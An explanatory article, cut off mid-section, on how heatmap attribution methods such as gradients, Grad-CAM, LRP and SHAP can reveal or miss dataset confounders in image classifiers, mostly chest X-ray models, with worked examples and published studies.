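# Heatmap explanations as a way to find dataset confounders: what they reveal and what they miss

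## What is a dataset confounder, and why can test accuracy hide it?

A dataset confounder is a variable that correlates with the label in a collection of images but is not what an image classifier should detect. For example, if most of the sick patients in a collection of X-rays come from the same hospital, the hospital is a confounder. A classifier can score well by recognising the hospital, and its developers may never notice, because the test images usually have the same pattern. Heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by how much it contributed to the model's output, are a common tool for finding confounders.

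An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of several labels, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Most are neural networks. To train one, developers collect images with known labels and set some aside as a test set. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on the remaining images, called the training set. Developers use the test set to estimate how well the network will do on new images. Accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.0.

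Nothing in this procedure specifies what the label means. In their survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) use the example of sorting photographs into land birds and water birds. A network that relies on the lake in the background can satisfy the training objective as well as one that relies on the bird. They call a correlation in the data spurious if it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the task as its designers intended it, and they say a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The term is also used here for the feature itself, which the model uses because it predicts the label in the training data, and which fails when that association changes.

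Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe research communities that study the same failure under different names and mostly cite their own work. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces.) "Confounder" is the most ambiguous of these terms. In causal inference it means a common cause of two variables, as when a patient's age affects both the risk of a disease and the look of the X-ray. Machine-learning papers often use it for any shortcut feature, which Steinmann and colleagues advise against. "Dataset confounder" is looser than the causal term because it requires only an association within the dataset, whatever the cause.

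### A rule that scores 90%

A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 chest X-rays from two hospitals, 500 of sick patients and 500 of healthy ones. Hospital A supplied 90% of the sick patients' X-rays and 10% of the healthy patients', and hospital B supplied the rest. A classifier could learn nothing about lungs and follow the rule "hospital A means sick". Here is how that classifier performs on three test sets of the same size.

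| Test set | Sick, from A | Sick, from B | Healthy, from A | Healthy, from B | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 900 | 90% |
| Balanced | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 500 | 50% |
| Reversed | 50 | 450 | 450 | 50 | 100 | 10% |

The rule is the same in every row. It is right about all sick patients from A and all healthy patients from B, and wrong about everybody else, so its accuracy is the share of test images in which hospital and label go together as they mostly did in training. AUC, counting ties as half, is 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10, so it gives no extra warning. The rule's accuracy on sick patients from B would expose it, because that is zero in all three test sets. Researchers call the lowest accuracy over all combinations of label and attribute the worst-group accuracy. They can compute it here only if somebody recorded the hospital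 and suspected that it mattered.

Suppose another classifier bases its predictions on the lungs and is 85% accurate wherever the patients come from. On the first test set, it scores five percentage points lower than the hospital rule, so a developer who keeps the best-scoring model would discard it.

Developers normally have the first test set, because they usually split one collection at random, which reproduces the collection's mix in both parts. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe this as a limitation of earlier studies of bias in chest X-ray models. Delzer and Bender note that it affects the choice between models as well as the final score.

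In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect in real networks. They recompressed the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into categories, using 22 combinations of JPEG settings, and randomly assigned one combination to each category. They then varied the share of images that received their category's combination, while the others received a random one. As that share rose, the networks scored higher on test images compressed by the same scheme. At high shares, they scored clearly lower on the original test images, even though the content of the photographs was the same. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) use the reversed test set to model the problem. One of their cases is a chest X-ray task in which the patient's sex is the confounder for pleural effusion, a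 build-up of fluid around the lungs.

Outside such experiments, a classifier tends to combine the shortcut with real evidence, and the damage is smaller and harder to interpret. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain on an X-ray means that the lung has probably been diagnosed already. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained classifiers for collapsed lung on up to 24,000 X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. With the largest training set, the AUC was 0.81 when half of the positive test cases had a drain, 0.85 when all of them did and 0.77 when none did. The 0.81 alone would not have revealed this gap. On X-rays from a different public collection the gap was wider, with an AUC of 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without. These figures come from different patients, so some of the gap may exist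 because their collapsed lungs were easier or harder to see for other reasons.

Steinmann and colleagues give several reasons why networks take the shortcut even when the real evidence is also there. The shortcut is often easier to learn and may be less noisy than the real evidence. Large networks can also memorise the exceptions. In the hospital example, only 100 of the 1,000 images contradict the rule, and a network with millions of adjustable numbers can memorise those individually without learning anything about disease.

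The survey also separates correlations that sampling creates from correlations that exist in the world. The hospital mix comes from sampling, so collecting the X-rays differently would remove it. Water birds do live near water, regardless of how the data is collected. Patient attributes are harder to classify. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, point out that breast cancer is more common in women and that a model which ignores such facts may perform worse in the clinic. They therefore reserve "shortcut learning" for an effect of a sensitive attribute (a personal characteristic such as sex, race or age) that makes the model less fair without improving its performance much. In their view, whether sex is a shortcut depends on what the model is for and can't be determined from the data alone.

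### Encoded is not the same as used

A model encodes an attribute if one can read the attribute from the model's internal features, and it uses the attribute if the attribute changes its predictions. Being able to read which hospital took an X-ray from a pneumonia classifier's internal features does not show that the classifier diagnoses by hospital.

Glocker and colleagues explain the difference by describing how a network is built. The backbone, a long series of layers, turns the image into a list of numbers called features (1,024 in the network they mainly studied). A final prediction layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give the score. To test for encoding, researchers freeze the backbone and replace the prediction layer with a new one trained to predict, say, the patient's sex from the same features. Encoding is common by this test. *The limits of fair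 medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found age, race and sex in the features of disease models for chest X-rays, skin images and eye images.

But the new layer has its own weights, so it may use a combination of features that reveals sex but that the original layer ignores. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Telling blue from orange and telling crosses from circles can depend on the same two features, combined in different ways. A new layer will then predict shape perfectly from the features of a network that classifies by colour, even though shape is irrelevant to colour. They compare the procedure to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity, because failure to predict the attribute shows that the original prediction layer isn't using it, but success doesn't show that it is.

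*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that a model may still take a patient's group into account even if its features reveal nothing about that group, because giving different groups the same distribution of features can require the model to treat them differently when computing those features.

Brown and colleagues found that models can encode a patient's age equally well but depend on it to very different degrees. They trained many models to detect pleural effusion and varied how strongly each one encoded age. Among models whose features predicted age equally well, with an average error of about nine years, performance differed by 1.6% on average per decade of patient age when the training data had no age difference between sick and healthy patients, and by 47% when the sick patients were about eleven years older.

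Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured how well image features encode 24 patient attributes and how much the detection of findings uses them, on a collection of 230,697 X-rays. A simple classifier predicted the patient's sex from the features of six pretrained networks with an AUC of 0.942. But when they subtracted the part of the features that varies linearly with sex, the AUC for detecting ten kinds of finding, such as pneumonia, fell by less than 0.001 on average. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.774, but subtracting it lowered the detection AUC the most, by 0.018. The method measures only linear use. A small neural network could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97 after the subtraction, so a more flexible classifier for the findings might have used what was left.

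### Where a shortcut lies, and whether a person can recognise it

Dataset confounders take many forms. *Ensuring medical AI safety* lists rulers, hair, colour shifts, scanner watermarks, and the sticking plasters that appear mostly next to benign moles in skin photographs. How easily a person can find a confounder by looking depends on where it lies and whether they can recognise it. A confounder may lie in a region of its own, in the same region as the evidence for the task, or across the whole image.

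| Shortcut | Where it lies | Can a person recognise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text tag in a corner | Region of its own | Yes, at a glance |
| Slight blur of the background | Region of its own (everything around the object) | Easily overlooked |
| Chest drain | Same region as the task evidence | Yes, after brief instruction |
| Colour | Whole image if it is a tint; on the object if the object is coloured | Usually |
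| Zoom | Whole image | Yes, once someone compares many images |
| Patient's sex in a chest X-ray | Spread over the image, task evidence included | Radiologists often can |
| JPEG compression | Whole image | Generally not |

A spatial shortcut is one that occupies a different region of the image from the task evidence. The term follows Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), who argue in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* that heatmap-based methods can find only spatial shortcuts. All other shortcuts are non-spatial. The chest drain is non-spatial, even though it is a distinct object with clear edges, because it sits in the chest, where a radiologist would look for the collapsed lung anyway.

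Whether a confounder is spatial, meaning that it occupies its own region of the image, is separate from whether it is visible. The two are easy to confuse because the standard example, the corner tag, is both. Zoom is visible but not spatial. In a public dataset of lemon photographs, Müller and colleagues found that close-ups tended to be labeled "bad quality" and distant shots "good quality". Anyone can see how close a lemon is, yet as far as the researchers know, nobody had reported the pattern before. Background blur is spatial, but a viewer who looks straight at the blurred region may see nothing wrong with it.

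Whether someone recognizes a confounder also depends on their expertise and on the confounder itself. In the study by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, two data science students with no experience of medical images labeled the drains in the CheXpert images after learning from published guides what a drain looks like; a radiologist labeled the drains in the other collection. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience, to identify the patient's sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and only slightly better than chance on race. A simple classifier using the features of a pretrained model reached AUCs of 0.92 for female sex, 0.94 for the age group 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients.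 Sourget et al. (2024), in *Mask of truth*, similarly distinguish a pacemaker, which makes medical sense to the person who spots it, from the noise of a particular scanner, which does not.

### Why people turned to heatmaps

A heatmap shows how much each pixel or region of an image contributed to the model's output. Software computes these scores from the model and a single image, and usually overlays them on the image in colour. Heatmaps can reveal a confounder that nobody suspected, whereas measuring worst-group accuracy requires a record of the right attribute. Another method is to use a shifted test set, in which confounder and label go together differently than in training. This requires new data, and Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that it can expose a failure without locating the part of the image behind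 it. Delzer and Bender recall a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. A heatmap could reveal this by highlighting the tag instead of the horse. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) has readers create such a case by putting a white square in the corner of the training pictures of cars, and concludes that heatmaps can expose what accuracy alone cannot, provided that one knows to check. This works only if the heatmap can separate the shortcut's location from the task evidence, and the viewer recognises what is there.

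## How is a heatmap computed, and what does it show?

An attribution method computes a heatmap from a model and an image. Two methods can give very different heatmaps for the same model and image because they measure different things. In the formulas below, $x$ is the image, $x_i$ is the value of one pixel in one colour channel, and $S(x)$ is the model's score for the class of interest, such as "pneumonia".

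### Methods that use gradients

The simplest method is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it with a linear model, $S(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, in which the size of the weight $w_i$ shows how strongly the score responds to pixel $i$. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

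$$E_i(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, the pixel's gradient is 2. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes the gradients for all pixels in one pass from the output back to the input. The gradients show which pixels would change the score most if altered slightly, and these may not be the pixels that contributed most to the score.

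Gradient maps look grainy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that a pixel's gradient can swing widely between two images that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to add random noise $g_k$ to the image $n$ times and average the gradients:

$$E_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x + g_k)$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values worked best, and using more than about 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. These settings were chosen by looking at the maps, since nobody knows what the correct map of a photograph is.

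Averaging does little about saturation. Suppose the score depends only on the brightness $t$ of a text tag and stops rising halfway, so that $S = \min(2t, 1)$. At full brightness, $t = 1$, the gradient is zero, although the tag accounts for the entire score. Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients on the way from a baseline image $x'$, usually all zeros, to the real one:

$$E_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

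For the tag, the gradient is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the result is 1. In practice, software averages the gradient over a number of steps; Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) used 200 in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. The pixel scores add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, so each is a share of the difference between the model's scores for the image and the baseline. But Sundararajan and Taly (2018) point out in *A Note about* that a pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline always gets zero. With a black baseline, a black border around the X-rays from one hospital would therefore get zero, however much the model relied on it.

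Gradient times input is a related method that takes less computation than integrated gradients. It multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In a linear model, it gives the same result as integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Both methods assign zero importance to black pixels, even when the model relies on them.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Most image networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Ordinary backpropagation sends the gradient back through a ReLU wherever its output was positive. Guided backpropagation also discards the gradient wherever it is negative. If $f$ is the unit's output and $R$ the signal arriving from the layer above, the signal that continues downwards is

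$$R_{\text{down}} = \mathbf{1}[f > 0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\cdot R$$

The maps are crisp, but they are no longer gradients of the score, so a pixel's value does not measure how changing that pixel would affect the score.

### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image and produces a stack of grids, each recording where one learned feature occurs. Grad-CAM works with these grids, normally those of the last convolutional layer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the calculation in two steps. If $A^k_{uv}$ is the value of feature $k$ in grid cell $(u,v)$ and $Z$ is the number of cells, then

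$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad E_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ measures how much the score would rise if feature $k$ were stronger everywhere. The value of each cell in the map is the sum of the features there, multiplied by these weights, with negative sums set to zero. *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* (2021) explains that without this last step, the map can highlight more than the class of interest.

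The grid is coarse. In ResNet-18, a common network, an image of 224 by 224 pixels is reduced to a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and smooths the transitions between cells. This enlargement produces the soft round patches typical of Grad-CAM, so their outlines don't show the shape of the evidence. A small text tag beside the shoulder may produce a patch that covers part of the lung. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by the guided-backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

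Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score at the output and hands it back layer by layer. Each unit divides what it has received among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. With $a_j$ for the output of unit $j$ and $w_{jk}$ for its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer, the basic rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

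If unit $k$ holds 6 points of relevance and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Variants of the rule stabilise the denominator or favour positive contributions, and researchers often mix them. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) uses one rule in the first layer, another in the convolutional layers and the basic one near the output. LRP is therefore a family of methods, and two LRP maps of the same image can differ. According to Adebayo and colleagues, one member of the family is equivalent to gradient times input in networks that have only ReLUs and no additive constants.

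### Methods that hide parts of the image

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model. It covers a region $r$, runs the model again and records the difference:

$$E_r(x) = S(x) - S(x \text{ with } r \text{ covered})$$

*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early version, in which a grey patch covers different parts of the image while researchers track the probability of the correct class. Viviano and colleagues divided each image into a 15-by-15 grid and set one cell at a time to zero. Covering one region at a time can miss redundant evidence. If an X-ray carries two hospital tags and either is enough for the model, hiding only one doesn't change the output, so both get a score of zero.

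LIME and SHAP hide several regions at once. The software usually first divides the image into segments, which are patches of similar colour and texture. LIME then runs the model on many versions of the image with random segments hidden and fits a linear model to the results, $S \approx \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j z_j$, where $z_j$ is 1 if segment $j$ is visible and 0 if not. The fit gives more weight to versions closer to the original. The coefficient $\phi_j$ is the score of segment $j$.

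SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. If $v(A)$ is the model's score when only the segments in set $A$ are visible, and $d$ is the number of segments, then segment $j$ receives

$$\phi_j = \sum_{A \,\not\ni\, j} \frac{|A|!\,(d-|A|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(A \cup \{j\}) - v(A)\big]$$

This is the average change in the score when segment $j$ appears, over all orders in which the segments could appear. Each of the two redundant tags now gets half the credit, because each appears first in half of the orders. With 50 segments there are about $10^{15}$ sets, so software uses a sample of them.

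| Method | What it needs | What a score means | How fine the map is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Gradients | Change in the class score per tiny change in the pixel | Pixel |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients for noisy copies | The same, averaged over similar images | Pixel |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients along a path, and a baseline | Pixel's share of the difference between the scores of image and baseline | Pixel |
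| Guided backpropagation | Altered gradients | Positive influence, in no definite unit | Pixel |
| Grad-CAM | Feature grids and their gradients | Presence of features that raise the score | Coarse grid, enlarged |
| LRP | All weights and unit outputs | Share of the score under the chosen rules | Pixel |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | Change in the score when the region disappears | Patch |
| LIME | Outputs only | Segment's weight in a linear approximation | Segment |
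| SHAP | Outputs only | Average change in the score when the segment appears | Segment |

### What gets lost before anyone sees the map

All these methods produce numbers, which software turns into colours. A colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, so a gradient map starts with three scores per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues keep only the largest absolute value of the three, so a viewer cannot tell whether the model responded to brightness or to redness.

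Taking absolute values also removes the sign. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gives clearer heatmaps for photos of everyday objects, since the sign of a gradient often depends only on whether the object is darker or lighter than its background. The sign can matter for a confounder. In the two-hospital example, hospital A's tag raises the score for "sick" and hospital B's tag may lower it, but the two look alike without signs. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so its map for "sick" could leave out hospital B's tag.

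Software then commonly rescales each map so that its lowest value gets the darkest colour and its highest the brightest. Suppose integrated gradients attributes 4.0 points to the tag, 1.0 to the lungs and 0 to the rest for one model, and 0.04, 0.01 and 0 for another. The first model's score moved by 5 points and the second's by 0.05, yet the two rescaled heatmaps are identical. Sundararajan and Taly observed this effect on handwritten digits. As they replaced more of a network's learned weights with random ones, the sum of the integrated gradients shrank towards zero, but the rescaled heatmaps stayed as vivid as before.

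Other steps make maps easier to read or compare but discard more information, including how strongly the model relied on the brightest region. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest and would leave the remaining map almost black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile. For their illustrations, Viviano and colleagues cut the map at the 50th percentile, which leaves about half of the image coloured whether the evidence is concentrated or diffuse. Achara and colleagues average each map over a grid and replace the averages with ranks before comparing models, so a region that scores a hundred times as much as the next one looks the same as a region that scores only slightly more.

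### A highlighted region need not be associated with the label

A fixed colour scale would solve the rescaling problem, but *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with the scores themselves that changing the display can't fix.

Let the label $y$ be 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of a patch of lung and $x_2$ the brightness of a patch of empty background. The exposure $d$ varies from image to image, affects both patches equally and is independent of disease:

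$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

A model given only the background, $x_2$, can do no better than guess, while one given only the lung, $x_1$, does better but misclassifies bright exposures as disease. A model that uses both can subtract the background from the lung, $S = x_1 - x_2 = y$, and is always right. Its weights are 1 and −1, so a gradient map without signs colours the background as strongly as the lung. Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor. It carries no information about the label but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable.

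For a healthy patient with an exposure of 3, $x_1$ is 2 and $x_2$ is 3. With zero as the baseline or filling, integrated gradients, gradient times input, the basic LRP rule and occlusion all give the lung a score of 2 and the background a score of −3. SHAP gives the same scores if the average exposure is zero. Once the software drops the signs, the background is the brightest part of the map.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) covers the general case, in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. With correlation $c$ and noise levels $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best model gives the suppressor $c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight of the informative feature. If the correlation is 0.8 and the informative feature is three times as noisy, the suppressor gets 2.4 times the weight, so looking only at the highest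 scores doesn't exclude it. The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. So did pixel flipping, a popular test of heatmaps that removes the highlighted features and checks whether the model gets worse. Removing the suppressor does make the model worse, so a heatmap that highlights it passes the test.

The heatmap is right in the sense that the model does depend on the background, since painting over it changes the prediction. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of "important": influence on the model's output and statistical relation to the label. A developer may well want to know about the influence, since this model would fail on a scanner that exposes lung and background differently. But a dataset confounder is by definition associated with the label, and a heatmap highlights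 both confounders and suppressors, so a highlighted feature is not necessarily a confounder. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about sensitive attributes. A high score for a patient's sex may mean that the model predicts disease from sex, or that it is removing the effect of sex from other features, which would make its output less dependent on sex.

Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One computes each feature's covariance with the model's output across the dataset. In the example the output equals $y$, which is independent of the exposure, so the background's covariance with it is zero. Such methods need the data as well as the model, whereas most heatmap software processes one image at a time. Haufe and colleagues mention extensions to non-linear models that did better than older methods in tests. The two-feature example proves that a feature can be highlighted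 without being associated with the label. It does not estimate how often this happens in real images, where, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge, few variables are perfectly independent of the label.

### Does the map depend on what the model has learned?

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some heatmaps look like the output of an edge detector, a classical program that outlines sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier. They therefore proposed two sanity checks. In the first, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down to the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the second, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a heatmap stays the same, it cannot be showing what the model learned. They ran the checks on a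 large photograph classifier and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, and the maps still ranked the pixels in a similar order when signs were ignored. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the image's shapes show through whatever the gradient is. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that the bird's outline also persists in LRP maps.

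Sundararajan and Taly, replying to an earlier version of the study, argued that part of the failure came from how the maps were compared. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline they get a score of zero from any network. Two maps that share so many zeros correlate highly even if their other scores are random. On the remaining pixels the correlation dropped to about 0.4, which is what multiplying the same digit by random numbers produces. This defends the numbers that integrated gradients computes, but it doesn't help a viewer who sees an unsigned heatmap and recognises a bird.

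Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a different objection, that the choice of task had influenced the result. A digit image contains a single white object on black, which is also what a correct map should highlight. A random network may respond to that object too, so its map can resemble a correct one even if the method has no fault. They built tasks in which a correct map would differ from a random network's map. In one, the network had to detect whether the lower half of a digit was missing. In another, the images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. In a third, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On all of these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different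 maps for trained and random networks, and in the tasks with two objects it highlighted the right one.

Yona and Greenfeld show that a method can fail the check on one task and pass it on another, and they conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Their evidence consists of example maps and covers only guided backpropagation and the input gradient. It does not overturn the finding that guided backpropagation maps barely depend on the model when the images are ordinary photographs, which are what someone auditing a classifier usually has.

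Binder and colleagues found that the randomisation check can also rank methods wrongly. Maps of pure random noise score very well because no two resemble each other, so grainy methods such as the input gradient have an advantage. Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, and a correct map should leave the grass dark both before and after the later layers are randomised. In Binder and colleagues' comparison, guided backpropagation and several kinds of LRP scored poorly on randomisation but clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients at predicting the effect of covering parts of the image. The suppressor problem limits what that second test proves, since maps also score well for highlighting any region whose removal hurts the model.

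Researchers have since adjusted the test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that averages out noise and another that avoids the biased similarity measures. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the original test but omits one common similarity measure because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic.

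Results still vary with the network. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease classifiers, compared maps for 40 images of apple plants. When the final classifier was randomized, the rank correlation with the original map fell to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81 after the next block of layers was also randomized, and it fell to 0.32 or lower only when randomization went further. SmoothGrad had passed the label-shuffling check of Adebayo and colleagues, in which its maps changed substantially, so passing one check on one network does not guarantee passing a different check on another.

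Vision transformers work differently from convolutional networks and offer a new way to make heatmaps. A transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and in each layer computes attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on every other patch. Attention rollout multiplies these weights through the layers to estimate how much information from each patch of the image reaches the output, giving one score per patch.

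*qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a transformer for medical images. When all the model's weights were randomized, integrated gradients changed most, while a version of attention rollout produced nearly the same map as before, as measured by cosine similarity (which is 1 for proportional maps). But cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values. The model's built-in heatmap fails the randomization check by this measure, with a similarity of 0.96, but passes when only the brightest tenth of its patches are compared, because their overlap with the original brightest tenth was 0.109, close to the roughly 0.10 expected by chance.

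Other transformer results are more favourable. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation for a transformer designed to give patch-level heatmaps. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), heatmaps from the gradient-based method Grad-ECLIP changed visibly on a standard transformer, though that is a judgement by eye. Results for transformers are therefore mixed, as they are for convolutional networks.

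*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, and the suppressor example shows why. The gradient of $x_1 - x_2$ is (1, −1). It passes the checks because it changes when someone randomises the model's weights, but it still gives the empty background as much importance as the lung. Testing whether a heatmap points to a real shortcut requires a different method, such as planting a shortcut in the training images and checking whether the heatmap highlights it.

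## Which shortcuts have heatmaps exposed in medical images?

Researchers can't know in advance which shortcuts a hospital's own images contain, so the most convincing investigations have two steps. A heatmap suggests that the model relies on part of the image, and the researchers then edit that part and measure how much the output changes. In some of the best-known cases, researchers skipped the second step or used a weaker test instead. Nearly all of these cases involve chest X-rays.

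### The hospital's metal token

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's patient network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

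A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on each training hospital separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The pooled score is higher because AUC is computed from pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and roughly three quarters of the pooled pairs match a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH. Knowing the hospital is enough to rank those pairs correctly. A rule that ignored the image and ranked each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

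Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana.

The study's heatmaps come from this second network, so they show how a network can recognise a hospital, not what the pneumonia network used. The method, which is closely related to Grad-CAM, uses the weights of the final prediction layer to score a 7-by-7 grid. Averaged over 100 NIH X-rays, the scores were highest in the corners. On individual images, the brightest spot was often the laterality marker, a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. These markers differ between hospitals.

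The heatmaps make the token look more important than it was. The researchers subtracted each map's average to make the token stand out, which hid regions of ordinary influence. Before that step, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, and every image had at least 21 such cells. Some of these cells may have picked up the token from a distance, since each cell in a deep network's last grid draws on pixels well outside its own square. But Zech and colleagues also suspect differences in scanner settings, image processing and compression, which would affect the whole image. If they are right, painting over the token would not have stopped the network from recognising the hospital.

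The researchers edited the dataset rather than the images. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
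| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on images from the two training hospitals, but this gain disappeared on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that pneumonia networks exploit the hospital when it helps predict the diagnosis, but it doesn't show which features they use. The Indiana figures are also imprecise, by up to about 0.1 in either direction, because only 39 of the X-rays there had a pneumonia label.

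The researchers made one of the study's discoveries without heatmaps. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays with no errors on 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed only when they looked through the images themselves that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

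### Swapped markers and moved shoulders

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many papers reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays almost perfectly. Their training data usually took COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and all other X-rays from another, so any difference between the collections coincided exactly with the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a dataset the same way to see what such networks learn. They combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays that others had gathered from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from NIH.

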